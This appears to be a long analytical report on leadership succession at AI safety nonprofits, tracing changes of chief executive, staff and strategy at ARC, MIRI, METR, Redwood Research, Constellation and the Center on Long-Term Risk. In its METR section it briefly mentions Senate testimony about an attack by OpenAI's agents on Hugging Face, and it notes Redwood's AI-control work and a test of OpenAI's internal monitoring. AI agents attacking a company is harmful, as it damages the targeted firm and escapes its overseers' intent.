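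The OpenAI appointment also shows how a founder's outside roles can affect the people around them. One commenter on Christiano's statement, who had also once been affiliated with OpenAI, had resigned from Constellation over the appointment. The commenter described Christiano's worldview as the biggest influence on Constellation's strategy. Another commenter doubted that Christiano still had such influence after years of near silence. People who distrust OpenAI may now hesitate to work at ARC, even though ARC itself did nothing.

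### Changes in staff

ARC's staff page from September 2026 lists Christiano as executive director, so it must have been written after his return. The earlier roles in the table come from recruitment pages, research posts and the visitor's account, because these are easier to date than old versions of the staff page.

| Researcher | Earlier role at ARC | On the September 2026 list? |
|---|---|---|
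| Paul Christiano | Founder; led the theory team in 2023 | Yes |
| Jacob Hilton | Permanent member in 2023; later executive director | Yes |
| Mark Xu | Permanent member in 2023 | No |
| David Matolcsi | Researcher; had left by 2025 | No |
| Eric Neyman | Researcher; wrote the 2025 post on sampling | No |
| George Robinson | Contributed to at least two research posts | No |
| Victor Lecomte | Contributed to joint research in 2026 | Yes |
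| Wilson Wu | Contributed to joint research in 2026 | Yes |
| Mike Winer | Affiliated with ARC in December 2025 while a physics postdoc | Yes |

Neyman's absence is notable because he wrote the main public explanation of the new goal. Robinson worked on the joint research with Christiano. ARC gives no reason for either absence, and nothing in the record connects them to the change of leader. Both may have left before that change, and Robinson may never have been a permanent employee, since ARC's posts often credit visitors and outside collaborators. Two people are a large share of a team this small, but people also leave small research groups for ordinary reasons such as university jobs. The team also gained Winer, who was already affiliated with ARC while at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and had joined the full-time researchers by September.

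### Did ARC outgrow its founder?

There is a good case that ARC came through Christiano's departure well. Under Hilton, it kept its mission, resumed hiring, adopted a goal that outsiders could check and produced algorithms that met that goal in simple cases. Hilton led ARC for about two years and stayed on afterwards, which suggests the change of leadership wasn't hostile. Christiano's return is also some evidence that ARC was in good shape. He had plenty of other options and came back partly because ARC was now making "a specific and falsifiable technical bet", which it had adopted under Hilton.

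On the other hand, Christiano got his old job back. He could have returned as research lead under Hilton, but ARC changed its chief executive instead. He announced the return in the first person, as his own decision about where he could do the most good, and the plans for rapid growth came with him. ARC had also left some of its hardest conceptual questions largely untouched while he was away. All this is consistent with ARC having run well under a successor but still treating the top job as Christiano's whenever he wanted it.

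The first case is stronger on day-to-day research, and the second is stronger on authority. Hilton's tenure shows that a colleague who already knew the agenda could lead the work and improve it, at least while Christiano was still available. It doesn't show that ARC could have recruited a leader from outside, or that Hilton could have overruled Christiano on a major change of direction. ARC would face a harder test if the approach failed within the 6 to 12 months Christiano has in mind. It would then need someone to choose a new agenda, and by then he might be spending more of his week in government or at OpenAI.

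## MIRI's 2023 change of chief executive with its former leaders still in place

Nobody left MIRI when it changed its chief executive in 2023. Malo Bourgon moved up from chief operating officer, Nate Soares gave up the top job to become president, and Eliezer Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Bourgon works alongside the two people who set MIRI's direction before him, whereas Christiano had taken a job elsewhere while Hilton ran ARC. In the three years since, MIRI has dropped most of its technical research, launched a bestselling book and rebuilt its reserves. It is harder to establish how much of that came from the change of chief executive.

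### From Muehlhauser to Soares

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Luke Muehlhauser led it for three years before leaving in 2015 to do research at the charity evaluator GiveWell, as Krakovna (2015) reported in *MIRI's New Executive Director*. Soares took over that June. He had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and had been a MIRI researcher for little more than a year. In an introduction that MIRI (2015) published, he wrote that this was his first professional leadership role. He had spent much of the previous few weeks talking with Muehlhauser, who was to remain a close adviser.

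That was a conventional succession, in which the old chief executive left and a colleague took over after a short handover. Soares came from the research staff, and enlarging it was one of his top priorities. Bourgon handled much of the daily management. He had joined in 2012 after a master's degree in engineering and worked as a program management analyst before becoming COO, according to MIRI's *Our Team*.

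MIRI's changes of direction did not coincide with its changes of chief executive. Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) reviews these changes of direction. MIRI turned to agent foundations in 2013, early in Muehlhauser's time, and Soares kept that focus when he took over. In 2017 it began a second, engineering-heavy research program. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this program had largely failed, because "neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope in it" to make it their main effort. The program's future therefore depended on Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence as well as that of Soares, the chief executive.

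### The new roles

Bourgon began a trial as chief executive in February 2023 and was formally appointed in June. MIRI's supporters learned of both only in October, from *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) by Gretta Duleba, MIRI's new communications manager. They had no regular source of news in the meantime, because MIRI published no newsletter between July 2022 and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

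The table compares the roles before the change, after it and in spring 2026, when MIRI's *Team* page listed five leaders, 21 other staff and five board members.

| Person | Before the change | After the change | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon | COO | CEO | CEO |
| Nate Soares | Executive director, board member | President, board member | President, board member |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Senior research fellow, board member | Senior research fellow, board chair | Co-founder, board member |
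| Edwin Evans | Board chair | Board member | Board member |
| Alex Vermeer | Ran the operations team | COO | COO |
| Jimmy Rintjema | Ran much of business operations | Chief financial officer | Chief financial officer |
| Lisa Thiergart | New to MIRI | Research manager | Not listed |
| Gretta Duleba | New to MIRI | Communications manager | Not listed |

The people MIRI promoted had already been doing much of their new jobs. Vermeer had worked with Bourgon for more than a decade, and Rintjema had been at MIRI since 2015. Little practical knowledge had to be passed on, so MIRI largely avoided the usual danger of a handover, that nobody knows how things work once the old leader has gone.

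The division of authority was less clear. Duleba wrote that Bourgon was taking on much more decision-making power and more responsibility for steering the organization, but that Soares would keep "a central role in guiding MIRI and setting our vision and strategy". Yudkowsky, she wrote, had become chair because his views already strongly influenced MIRI's direction. She didn't explain who would prevail if the three disagreed about strategy. Bourgon has no seat on the board, which decides whether he keeps his job. Soares and Yudkowsky hold two of its five votes.

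### Separate research budgets

The three leaders disagreed about which technical research directions were most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund the work he favored. MIRI also paid for some research as an organization. Duleba gave no amounts and didn't say how long the arrangement would last.

A chief executive normally settles such disputes by deciding what to fund. With separate budgets, Bourgon could support a project that Soares thought hopeless, and Soares could support one that Bourgon thought hopeless, without either having to persuade the other. That suits a field where nobody knows which approach will work. It also spared a new chief executive an early fight with his predecessor. The drawback was that Bourgon didn't control all of MIRI's research spending, and the other two budget holders sat on the board that set the budgets.

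The arrangement made research somewhat less dependent on any one person's judgment, at least in principle. It couldn't help a line of work that all three had lost confidence in, or one that cost more than a single budget could cover.

### Reasons for the change

Soares described the change as "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo". He wrote that Bourgon had run MIRI day to day for many years and had once acquired a rural residence for staff who wanted to avoid cities during the COVID pandemic. Soares also cited low morale in recent years and the few hopeful paths he had seen for MIRI. Growing awareness of AI had since opened up social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

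A reader commenting on Duleba's announcement asked why MIRI would make the status quo official if morale was low. Bourgon replied that the status quo Soares had in mind was the division of labor. Over about seven years as COO, Bourgon had gradually taken on work that usually belongs to a chief executive, but Soares was "definitely still the one in charge" and strongly influenced MIRI's culture and the story it told about itself.

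Bourgon said that most people at MIRI were pessimistic about humanity's chances. By his account, Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they once believed in, had found nothing to replace it, and showed their despair openly. He thought it had been "rough" for the staff to see this in both the chief executive and the founder. He considered himself stronger than Soares at some kinds of management and hoped to rally people in a way Soares hadn't.

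The reader wasn't satisfied, and argued that because good morale is generally better for organizations, MIRI needed some special reason to think that open despair worked better. The only available defense, in the reader's view, was that despair matched the facts. Feelings don't have to follow from facts in that way. Another commenter thought this had the history backwards, because optimists had kept avoiding the arguments for pessimism until some people decided to be extremely blunt.

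Bourgon's answer resolves the first objection, because he had already taken over day-to-day management but not influence over morale. It also means that "enshrinement of the status quo" understated the change, since replacing Soares was a substantial step if he really had been in charge of the culture. The second objection is harder to answer, because Soares and Yudkowsky remained two of the most prominent people at MIRI. A new chief executive could reduce the effect of their gloom but not eliminate it. MIRI has published nothing comparable about morale since, so whether it improved is unknown.

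### Policy and communication ahead of research

Bourgon's strategy update in January 2024 set three objectives. MIRI would push for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, explain the danger to a wide audience, and continue to fund a range of research. The first two were likely to take priority over the third. He said MIRI had changed its strategy mainly because it had grown more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded to warnings better than it had expected. Later that year, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) stated the goal more bluntly, as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

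One MIRI staff member disagreed in a note attached to the update, arguing that research would remain MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The staff member wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading AI companies and academics than from seeking major regulation within one to three years.

MIRI soon did some of what the dissenter had asked for. In February 2024 Thiergart founded its technical governance team, according to MIRI's *Lisa Thiergart* page. The team studies questions such as how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement to stop building advanced AI. It has since drafted a sample treaty, answered government requests for comment, and taken part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI.

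MIRI's policy work grew more than it had expected when it announced its new leadership. In October 2023, Duleba thought MIRI was unlikely to set up a policy division, partly because US law limits charities' spending on lobbying. A colleague doubted that talks with policymakers should become an important focus, since MIRI had little expertise there. In a written statement to a US Senate forum on AI risk the next month, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as a research nonprofit studying the technical challenges of making AI safe. Two years later, MIRI (2025) reported that its staff were spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington, and that Bourgon had just testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

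### The end of the agent foundations team

Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the agent foundations team and, in MIRI's word, "sponsored" it. They came to doubt that such work could produce significant results in time and turned to other priorities. MIRI's senior leaders considered giving the team a new focus, but it left at the end of June 2024. In comments on MIRI's June newsletter, someone from the organization wrote that its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the commenter still thought the work worth doing.

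The long decision took time away from research. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that discussions about the team's future, along with grant and job applications, had consumed much of his research time in the first half of the year. More than a month after losing his job, he still had no funding. An outsider who had been helping the team commented that several former members had applied for money through a new group called AFFINE and received only small amounts. This person had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but then concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than staying with an organization that had no hope for their work.

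This was an unusual case of key-person dependence. The team had no standing at MIRI apart from its sponsors, and it lost their support without anyone leaving. The separate research budgets didn't save it, perhaps because Bourgon shared the others' doubts or because his budget was too small to support several researchers.

MIRI (2025) wrote that it still supported a small amount of in-house alignment work. Its spring 2026 staff list included four people with general research titles, not counting the technical governance team, and ten with titles in communications, media, writing or outreach.

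### The managers hired in 2023

Neither manager named in the 2023 announcement still holds that position. Thiergart stayed for two years, first as research manager and then as research lead of the team she had founded. She now directs a task force on securing AI companies against the most capable attackers, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Thiergart* page. Duleba gave up the communications post but remains Yudkowsky's executive assistant and helps with special projects, according to MIRI's *Gretta Duleba* page.

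The three people MIRI promoted from within were all still in their posts in 2026, though five people are too few to show that internal candidates last longer. The team Thiergart started also survived her departure, so she achieved more than her absence from the staff list suggests. It still had four researchers in spring 2026, including Aaron Scher, who by the end of 2025 had been invited to speak on AI verification to the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General. Because of the turnover, MIRI's leadership today consists entirely of people who were there before 2023.

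### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Reviewers were divided, and its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI reported that interviews with Soares and Yudkowsky drew millions of views and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but considered it too early to measure the book's effect with confidence.

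The book took up most of the communications team's time that year. The team had about seven full-time employees, including the two authors, so about five people were supporting the public work of two. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from sales. *MIRI Comms is hiring*, a job advertisement, presented its plans for 2026 as building on the success of "Nate and Eliezer's book". MIRI was also open to hiring a national media figure for $500,000 a year.

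### Spending, reserves and donations

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Spending was highest in 2020, when the team was at its largest, and lowest in 2022, after MIRI had scaled back. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, so the new strategy would cost about as much as the old one.

For several years MIRI paid for this mainly from past gifts. Cryptocurrency donations had greatly enlarged its reserves in 2021, and it ran no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025. Because MIRI was hardly asking donors for money, the collapse in contributions after 2021 is weak evidence that they disliked the new leadership or strategy.

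| Date | Reserves |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | About $20 million |
| End of 2024, as projected that year | $16 million |
| End of 2025, as projected without new donations | $10 million |
| Spring 2026 | Roughly triple the level before the fundraiser and 2026 gifts |

MIRI aims to hold two years of spending in reserve. Its middle estimate for the 2026 budget was $8 million, which put the target at $16 million. It was $6 million short, and made that amount the goal of its December 2025 fundraiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on large-scale risks, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

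MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors plus the full match, for a total of $3.4 million. This was 57% of the goal but still MIRI's best fundraising result. More than two thirds of the donors' money arrived on or after Christmas Day. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 195 of the donors were new and gave 38% of the donated money.

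MIRI's finances recovered in early 2026, largely because of one donor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal. Together with the rest of the fundraiser, these gifts came to $16.3 million, about 61% of it from Moskovitz.

### What Bourgon can take credit for

MIRI began turning toward the public before Bourgon formally took charge. In the comments on Duleba's announcement, one of its staff recalled that by late December 2022 MIRI had joined public calls to stop building advanced AI, mostly on principle and because it lacked better ideas. Yudkowsky gave a widely heard podcast interview in February 2023, the month Bourgon's trial began. In March he called for a worldwide halt in a *TIME* article that was the magazine's most-read page for a week. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made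 ordinary people far more willing to listen.

The new strategy also influenced the choice of chief executive. Soares thought Bourgon suited the job partly because of the political openings that had just appeared. Comparing MIRI before and after June 2023 therefore mixes Bourgon's contribution with the circumstances that made him the right choice.

MIRI would likely have moved into public campaigning under Soares as well. Soares and Yudkowsky had already given up on their main research program, and both wanted to warn the public. They could probably have written the book with Bourgon as COO, though perhaps with less help from the staff.

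Bourgon's influence is easier to see in the rest of the organization. MIRI hired and trained two new teams, and policy work became a major activity within two years of staff doubting it would. Bourgon did much of that work himself. According to MIRI, most of its contact with policymakers and national security officials by late 2025 had gone through him, Soares or the governance researchers. Thiergart also deserves part of the credit, since she founded the governance team.

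MIRI built up slowly. Its staff explained that 2024 looked quiet from outside because they were recruiting, training people, moving to a larger office and working on long projects. Some supporters complained about the lack of visible results. A chief executive who only sought attention might have produced more in 2024 and had less to show in 2026, but there is no comparison to test that.

### From research to public voice

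MIRI depends far less on Yudkowsky and Soares for research than it did in 2020, mainly because it does much less of the research that depended on them. Nobody took over their role of judging which alignment problems mattered, but others have kept the governance team going after Thiergart started it. An employee answering questions about *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) thought that projects there "pretty much only have a shot" when someone with a clear vision owns them. If so, MIRI's projects still depend on individuals, though on more of them than before.

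Public communication should in principle be easier to hand over to new staff than theoretical research. Reporters often ask why people can't just unplug a dangerous AI, and Duleba pointed out that answering doesn't require a research background. MIRI's staff had collected a couple of dozen such questions, which covered most of what the press and public wanted to know. A new spokesperson can learn those answers in weeks, while a new researcher might need years to develop a founder's sense of which theorems matter.

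Audiences can still attach their trust or distrust to particular people. Critics seized on a line in Yudkowsky's *TIME* article about being willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Duleba, who had helped edit the draft before joining MIRI, later called the wording a mistake. In the discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, a critic accused Yudkowsky and others at MIRI of answering disagreement with anger and asked how they could succeed at advocacy. Duncan Sabien, who defended Yudkowsky's views there as a MIRI employee, stressed that he couldn't speak with authority for Yudkowsky or Soares. Staff can repeat the argument, but critics who press on the details want to hear from Yudkowsky and Soares themselves.

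MIRI's public outreach seems to be spreading to more people. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) lists five appearances by Soares, two by Bourgon and none by Yudkowsky among MIRI's media highlights for spring 2026. Bourgon also spent a full episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking in May discussing an international agreement on AI, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). AI StopWatch is a daily news and commentary service run by MIRI's writers and analysts, so it does not depend on Soares or Yudkowsky.

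MIRI's dependence on Soares and Yudkowsky fell in policy work and in management, where it had never been very high. MIRI came to depend on them for public communication instead of research, and by 2026 it relied more on Soares than on Yudkowsky for this. Its dependence fell least in strategy, where both men keep board seats and have great informal influence. When Scher wrote a public statement for MIRI in the autumn of 2026, MIRI published it with the endorsement of Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, apparently because the chief executive's endorsement alone was not enough.

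## Dividing research leadership from management at METR and Redwood Research

METR and Redwood Research each used to have a chief executive and a separate research leader. At both, the research leader is now also chief executive. MIRI, by contrast, gave its top job to a manager, while its research leaders kept much of their influence.

When a nonprofit separates research leadership from management, the head of research chooses the questions and methods, judges the results and supervises the researchers. The executive director or CEO handles money, contracts, pay and donor relations, and answers to the board for the whole organization. The head of research normally reports to the chief executive, which can be awkward if the researcher founded the organization and hired the chief executive.

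Dividing the roles is attractive mainly because it frees a good researcher from administration, which is also why ARC is looking for a chief of staff. It also limits the damage from a single departure. If each leader has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the other, the chance of losing both is about 2%, but the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Compared with having one leader, the organization loses leaders more often, but each loss usually does less damage. It also needs successors ready for two posts instead of one.

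The arrangement works badly for decisions that involve both research and management. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, and Ryan Greenblatt, a senior researcher there, discussed one in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025. Redwood was considering whether to spend about $1 million, a substantial part of its money, on a dataset for its research. Shlegeris thought that two weeks of an employee's time might halve the price, while Greenblatt was tempted to pay more and save the time. Datasets like this take so long to make that Redwood would have to do a lot of work before knowing whether the research would succeed. Someone has to weigh a manager's judgment of the price against a researcher's judgment of the experiment, and if that is always the head of research, the manager is chief executive only in name.

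### How ARC's evaluations team became METR

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, started the evaluations team at ARC in 2022. A team inside a nonprofit can have its own leader and reputation, but the parent employs the staff, holds the money and is legally responsible for the work. In a spin-out, the team's organizers register a new nonprofit with its own tax-exempt status, board and chief executive, and donors can give to it directly. The new nonprofit can also set its own rules. For example, METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies because it assesses those companies' models.

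Barnes's team had begun to attract its own donors before it separated. Giving What We Can, which promotes charitable giving, reported that Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser, recommended a $220,000 grant for the team. As of July 2023, the team could have made good use of millions of dollars more over the following 18 months.

The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and on 4 December that it had become METR, according to METR's *Updates* page. It described the separation as the end of an incubation period. Christiano's government appointment came four months later. If the team had still belonged to ARC, it would have had to replace its head just as he joined a government body with an interest in the team's tests of companies' AI models. Nothing suggests that anyone planned the spin-out to avoid this problem.

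Christiano kept some influence at METR for a while as a technical adviser and board member. He is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's page about him, which gives no date or reason. A conflict of interest is a plausible explanation. It could have come from his government job, because METR belongs to the AI Safety Institute's research consortium, or from his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, because METR assesses OpenAI's models.

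### Emma Abele's appointment and Barnes's return

Emma Abele joined Barnes's team in March 2023 as chief of staff. Her background was in fluid mechanics and in teaching people about large societal problems. According to METR's *Emma Abele* page from her time in charge, she gradually took on more of the work of building and managing the team, and made key decisions with Barnes. She also helped set up METR as a separate organization and became its president.

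On 26 April 2024, ten days after the government announced Christiano's appointment, METR made Abele executive director and Barnes head of research. METR didn't connect the two events. In the opening of its announcement, reproduced in PulseAugur's *METR names Emma Abele as new Executive Director*, METR wrote that it had been adjusting its leadership as it grew, to suit the team's needs and "the strengths of key team members". It said it had "formalized" the new structure, so Abele had probably been doing much of the job already. The handover was gentle because Abele had spent a year learning the work beside Barnes, who stayed at METR.

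METR's *Head of Operations*, a job advertisement probably from the summer of 2024, gives an idea of how the leaders divided the work. The recruit would report to a chief operating officer and agree priorities, hiring plans and budgets with that officer, the CEO and the head of research. Possible projects included fundraising drives, "culture change" and a "governance overhaul", which METR didn't explain. METR had about 20 people at the time and planned to have four of them in senior posts. It didn't specify who would decide if the CEO and the head of research disagreed.

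In October 2024, with Abele in charge, METR announced a grant from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR calls this its first funding on an institutional scale. We can't judge Abele's management from the grant, because donors were also paying for research that Barnes led, but the split clearly didn't deter them.

Abele has been on leave since February 2025, ten months after her appointment. She still advises METR and sits on its board, according to METR's current page about her. METR has not published a reason for the leave, and its list of updates has no post about Barnes becoming chief executive again, although it had announced the earlier change from Barnes to Abele. A 2025 copy of Wikipedia's *METR* article already named Barnes as CEO. Barnes probably took over when Abele went on leave, because METR would have needed a chief executive, but Barnes could also have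 returned to the role before then.

METR still divides its leadership, but differently. Barnes holds the top job and oversees the technical team, according to METR's *Beth Barnes* page. Chris Painter, who previously held a technology fellowship at the Defense Department's AI center, is METR's president. He leads its dealings with governments and AI companies and works to expand its assessments of AI risk, according to METR's *Chris Painter* page. METR didn't announce his appointment either, so its date is unknown. He held the title by 30 September 2026, when METR published his written testimony to the US Senate on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Stephanie Palla, the director of operations, works under them.

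This version avoids the awkwardness of a founder reporting to someone she recruited. It also gives METR a second person whom officials and companies know. But if Barnes left now, METR would lose its founder, research leader and chief executive at once, which the 2024 arrangement would have prevented.

METR has grown under Barnes. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and it now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy team. Demand for independent tests of AI rose sharply over the same period, so METR might have grown just as fast under Abele.

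### Redwood's two founders

Redwood never separated research leadership from management as clearly as METR did. Nate Thomas was chief executive and Shlegeris was chief technology officer, but Thomas also led research, according to his profile on The Org, a site that publishes organization charts. Greenblatt says that until around early 2023, Thomas and Shlegeris together made most of the decisions about whom to hire and when to expand.

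Their biggest decision was to grow quickly. Redwood had six or seven staff in mid-2021 and aimed to double its technical staff every six months. A year later it had about 20 people, many of them interns or part-timers. Shlegeris now calls the plan foolish, and wishes they had worked out what Redwood was good at before hiring so many people. He also thinks a larger staff would have worked far better if Ethan Perez or Rohin Shah, two experienced researchers Redwood was trying to recruit, had joined. Greenblatt was less sure, because Perez knew less in 2022 than he does now.

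Recruitment also affected the research. Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff, and Shlegeris felt pressure to make it look strong and competent. Redwood overstated the results when it released its first large project, on training a model never to continue a story with an injury. After complaints, it published an apology and a more cautious account. Having two leaders didn't prevent this, presumably because both wanted Redwood to grow.

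The growth plan failed along with the research it was meant to support. By the end of 2022, Shlegeris and Greenblatt had lost faith in Redwood's interpretability work. Some staff left because they cared about that work, and others because Shlegeris wasn't optimistic about keeping them. Greenblatt, who was taking a larger part in these decisions, preferred a small team, and Thomas and Shlegeris came to agree that Redwood had too many people. By late 2023 it had four full-time staff. The right team size depended on whether the research was working, so no manager could have set it without a view on the research.

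Shlegeris became chief executive partway through this contraction, probably around mid-2023. Thomas held the post for two years, and Redwood began its first big project in mid-2021, but the change came earlier if Thomas's term began before that project. Redwood doesn't seem to have announced the change or given a reason. In the podcast, Greenblatt recalled only that Redwood shrank until three researchers remained and Thomas was doing "most of the other stuff", which could mean Redwood's administration or Thomas's work at Constellation.

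Redwood turned to AI control, now its specialty, at about the same time. Shlegeris and Greenblatt attribute the shift to their disappointment with earlier projects and to a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who asked them what they would do if they had to align AI right away. Greenblatt then worked on the question full-time. Neither linked the shift to the change of chief executive.

### A chief executive who does research

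Under Shlegeris, Redwood nearly closed by choice. He and Greenblatt planned to publish their first paper on AI control, dissolve the organization and take jobs at AI companies, where they thought they could put the ideas into practice. When staff asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was "Not at all." The two later dropped the plan without fully explaining why. By then the third researcher had left for Anthropic, leaving only the two of them. They rebuilt Redwood to 12 full-time employees by 2025.

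A separate manager might have argued for keeping Redwood open, or at least given the staff a clearer answer. Managers have an interest in preserving their organizations, though, and a researcher willing to close one may be more honest about whether it is still useful. But when one person leads both the research and the organization, a change of mind about where to do the research can end everyone's job. Thomas could have objected if he was already chairing the board, but his view of the plan isn't on record.

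Combining the jobs may also have slowed the research. Redwood finished its first paper on AI control in about four months, with two or three people. The follow-up took 16 or 17 months. Shlegeris blamed divided attention, inexperienced staff and a flawed test environment, which he had built and the team was slow to fix. He didn't blame his duties as chief executive, though they must have taken up some of his time. His profile at Redwood Research lists him as CEO but describes his work as "research and writing", with no mention of management.

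Redwood may have lost its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, since the podcast. METR's current staff list includes him, but *Ryan Greenblatt*, a page on the website of Forethought, a research nonprofit where he is a board member, still lists him as Redwood's chief scientist. One of the two pages may be out of date, or he may work for both organizations. METR and Redwood cooperate closely. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one employee from each organization. If Greenblatt has left Redwood, only one of the pair who kept it going in 2023, Shlegeris, is still there.

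### Constellation's interim chief executive

Thomas went on to run Constellation, the research center where ARC is based. Constellation's *Chief Operating Officer*, an undated job advertisement, shows that the center at one stage divided its top job between a president and a CEO. The new officer would work with both on strategy but report to the president.

Thomas has since stepped down as Constellation's CEO too. The Org lists him as a former CEO who is now an adviser, although Redwood's website still calls him Constellation's CEO. By 2026 Nicole Ross was interim CEO, according to Constellation. She had led its convening team, which brings people in the field together, and had worked at Coefficient Giving and GiveWell. Her old team now has an interim director as well. Constellation's list of leaders no longer includes a president, though one employee's biography still mentions working with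 one. Constellation doesn't explain when or why Thomas left, and someone else may have held the job between him and Ross.

### Why the research leaders ended up in charge

One reading of METR and Redwood is that the leaders of a small research group can't really delegate its management, because every important decision depends on judgments about research. Redwood's history supports this, since how many people to hire, whether to buy a dataset and whether the organization should exist were each partly research questions. A chief executive who couldn't answer them would have had to rely on Shlegeris or Greenblatt, and so would have been carrying out their strategy.

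But both organizations also had simpler reasons for their choices. Abele went on leave and Thomas had another organization to run. Barnes and Shlegeris were already there, knew the work and had the trust of staff and donors. When Redwood was at its smallest, a full-time manager's salary would have been a large share of the payroll. Neither organization has described a search for an outside candidate, so it's impossible to tell whether either looked for one.

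METR's experience under Abele counts against the stronger claim. METR won its first large institutional grant while she was executive director, and there is no public sign of a dispute over strategy. MIRI's chief executive also came from operations and has held the job for more than three years. Both managers had worked with the research leaders before taking over, so their success is weak evidence of how an outsider would do.

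The evidence better fits the view that managers can take over most of the work, but that the final say over strategy tends to return to the research leader when the manager leaves. In February 2025, METR perhaps lacked someone like Abele, with a year or more of experience as deputy, who could step up. At both METR and Redwood, the manager left first, whereas organizations that divide the top job usually think about what happens if the famous researcher leaves.

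Both managers still sit on the boards, Thomas as Redwood's chair, so Barnes and Shlegeris answer partly to their own predecessors.

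## Departures caused by changed beliefs, death or other work

METR and Redwood have said little about why their managers left, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) stated publicly that its executive director, Jesse Clifton, left because he no longer believed anyone could tell whether the work did good. The cause of a departure largely determines how long an organization has to prepare and how much the person leaving can pass on. Clifton reached his conclusion over about a year, in discussion with colleagues, while Peter Eckersley, the founder of the AI Objectives Institute, learned he had cancer a week before he died.

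### Jesse Clifton's change of mind

CLR, a London charity, tries to prevent futures of extreme suffering, which it calls "s-risks" and thinks would most likely involve advanced AI. Volunteers started it in 2013. Clifton later led it for about five years and supplied much of its research agenda. When he resigned, one reader credited him with describing the main problems of cooperation and conflict between AI systems as early as 2019, in an agenda he wrote alone.

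In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) announced in January that he was stepping down. He had become convinced that people are "clueless" about whether attempts to reduce s-risks decrease or increase expected suffering, and he didn't think someone with that view should lead CLR.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, later summarized the argument in *Cluelessness* (2026). Anything people do now could affect the whole future, mostly through consequences that nobody has thought of. A person who calls one action better than another for everyone affected needs some reason to expect that an ideally rational version of themselves would agree. People may understand the distant future too coarsely to have such a reason. Suppose one defensible set of assumptions implies that a project will prevent 100 units of suffering, and another implies that it will cause 80.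 The average depends on how much weight each gets, and any choice of weights is arbitrary. Some critics reply that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has grounds for thinking they cancel exactly, since discovering one new effect should change a person's view of those still undiscovered.

Even if the argument is right, people can still be guided by honesty or compassion, which don't depend on adding up consequences across the whole future. Clifton moved toward animal welfare because he thought his values as a whole were more likely to favor it, though he was unsure whether cluelessness undermined that conclusion too.

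One reader of DiGiovanni's summary objected that cluelessness can never change a decision, because if no action is better than any other, people may as well carry on with what they were doing. By that reasoning Clifton could have stayed, but an executive director has to persuade staff and donors that the work does good, and Clifton would have struggled to do that honestly.

The disagreement divided CLR by team. The other conceptual researchers (DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé) had come to a view similar to Clifton's, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. This was awkward for the board because the people who had thought hardest about the question had lost confidence. However, the four worked closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

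### The handover to Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) divided Clifton's job between two staff members. Tristan Cook, who had led the community team for a few months, became managing director. Mia Taylor, who led empirical research, became interim research director. According to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), CLR chose insiders for their "deep familiarity" with its work. The report dates Clifton's resignation to late 2024 and the new team's formal start to February 2025, so the board probably knew some weeks before the public did.

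Cook and Taylor wrote that they took the arguments for cluelessness seriously but remained convinced that CLR should keep trying to reduce s-risks. Their first priority was to decide on CLR's direction. CLR had little choice but to appoint its new leaders before it had a new strategy, because the person who would normally have drafted one no longer believed in the goal.

According to a footnote in the announcement, Taylor would spend the next four months exploring other options before deciding whether to stay longer. Staff and donors therefore knew from the start that half of the new leadership might be temporary, and the board knew roughly when it might need a replacement.

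CLR was also short of experienced managers. Its senior management team had consisted of Clifton and one other person, and the other post changed hands twice in 2024. Amrit Sidhu-Brar held it until June and Harry Day until December. Abraham Rowe then took over, and worked as a part-time chief operating officer throughout 2025. He had been in the post for about a month when Clifton stepped down.

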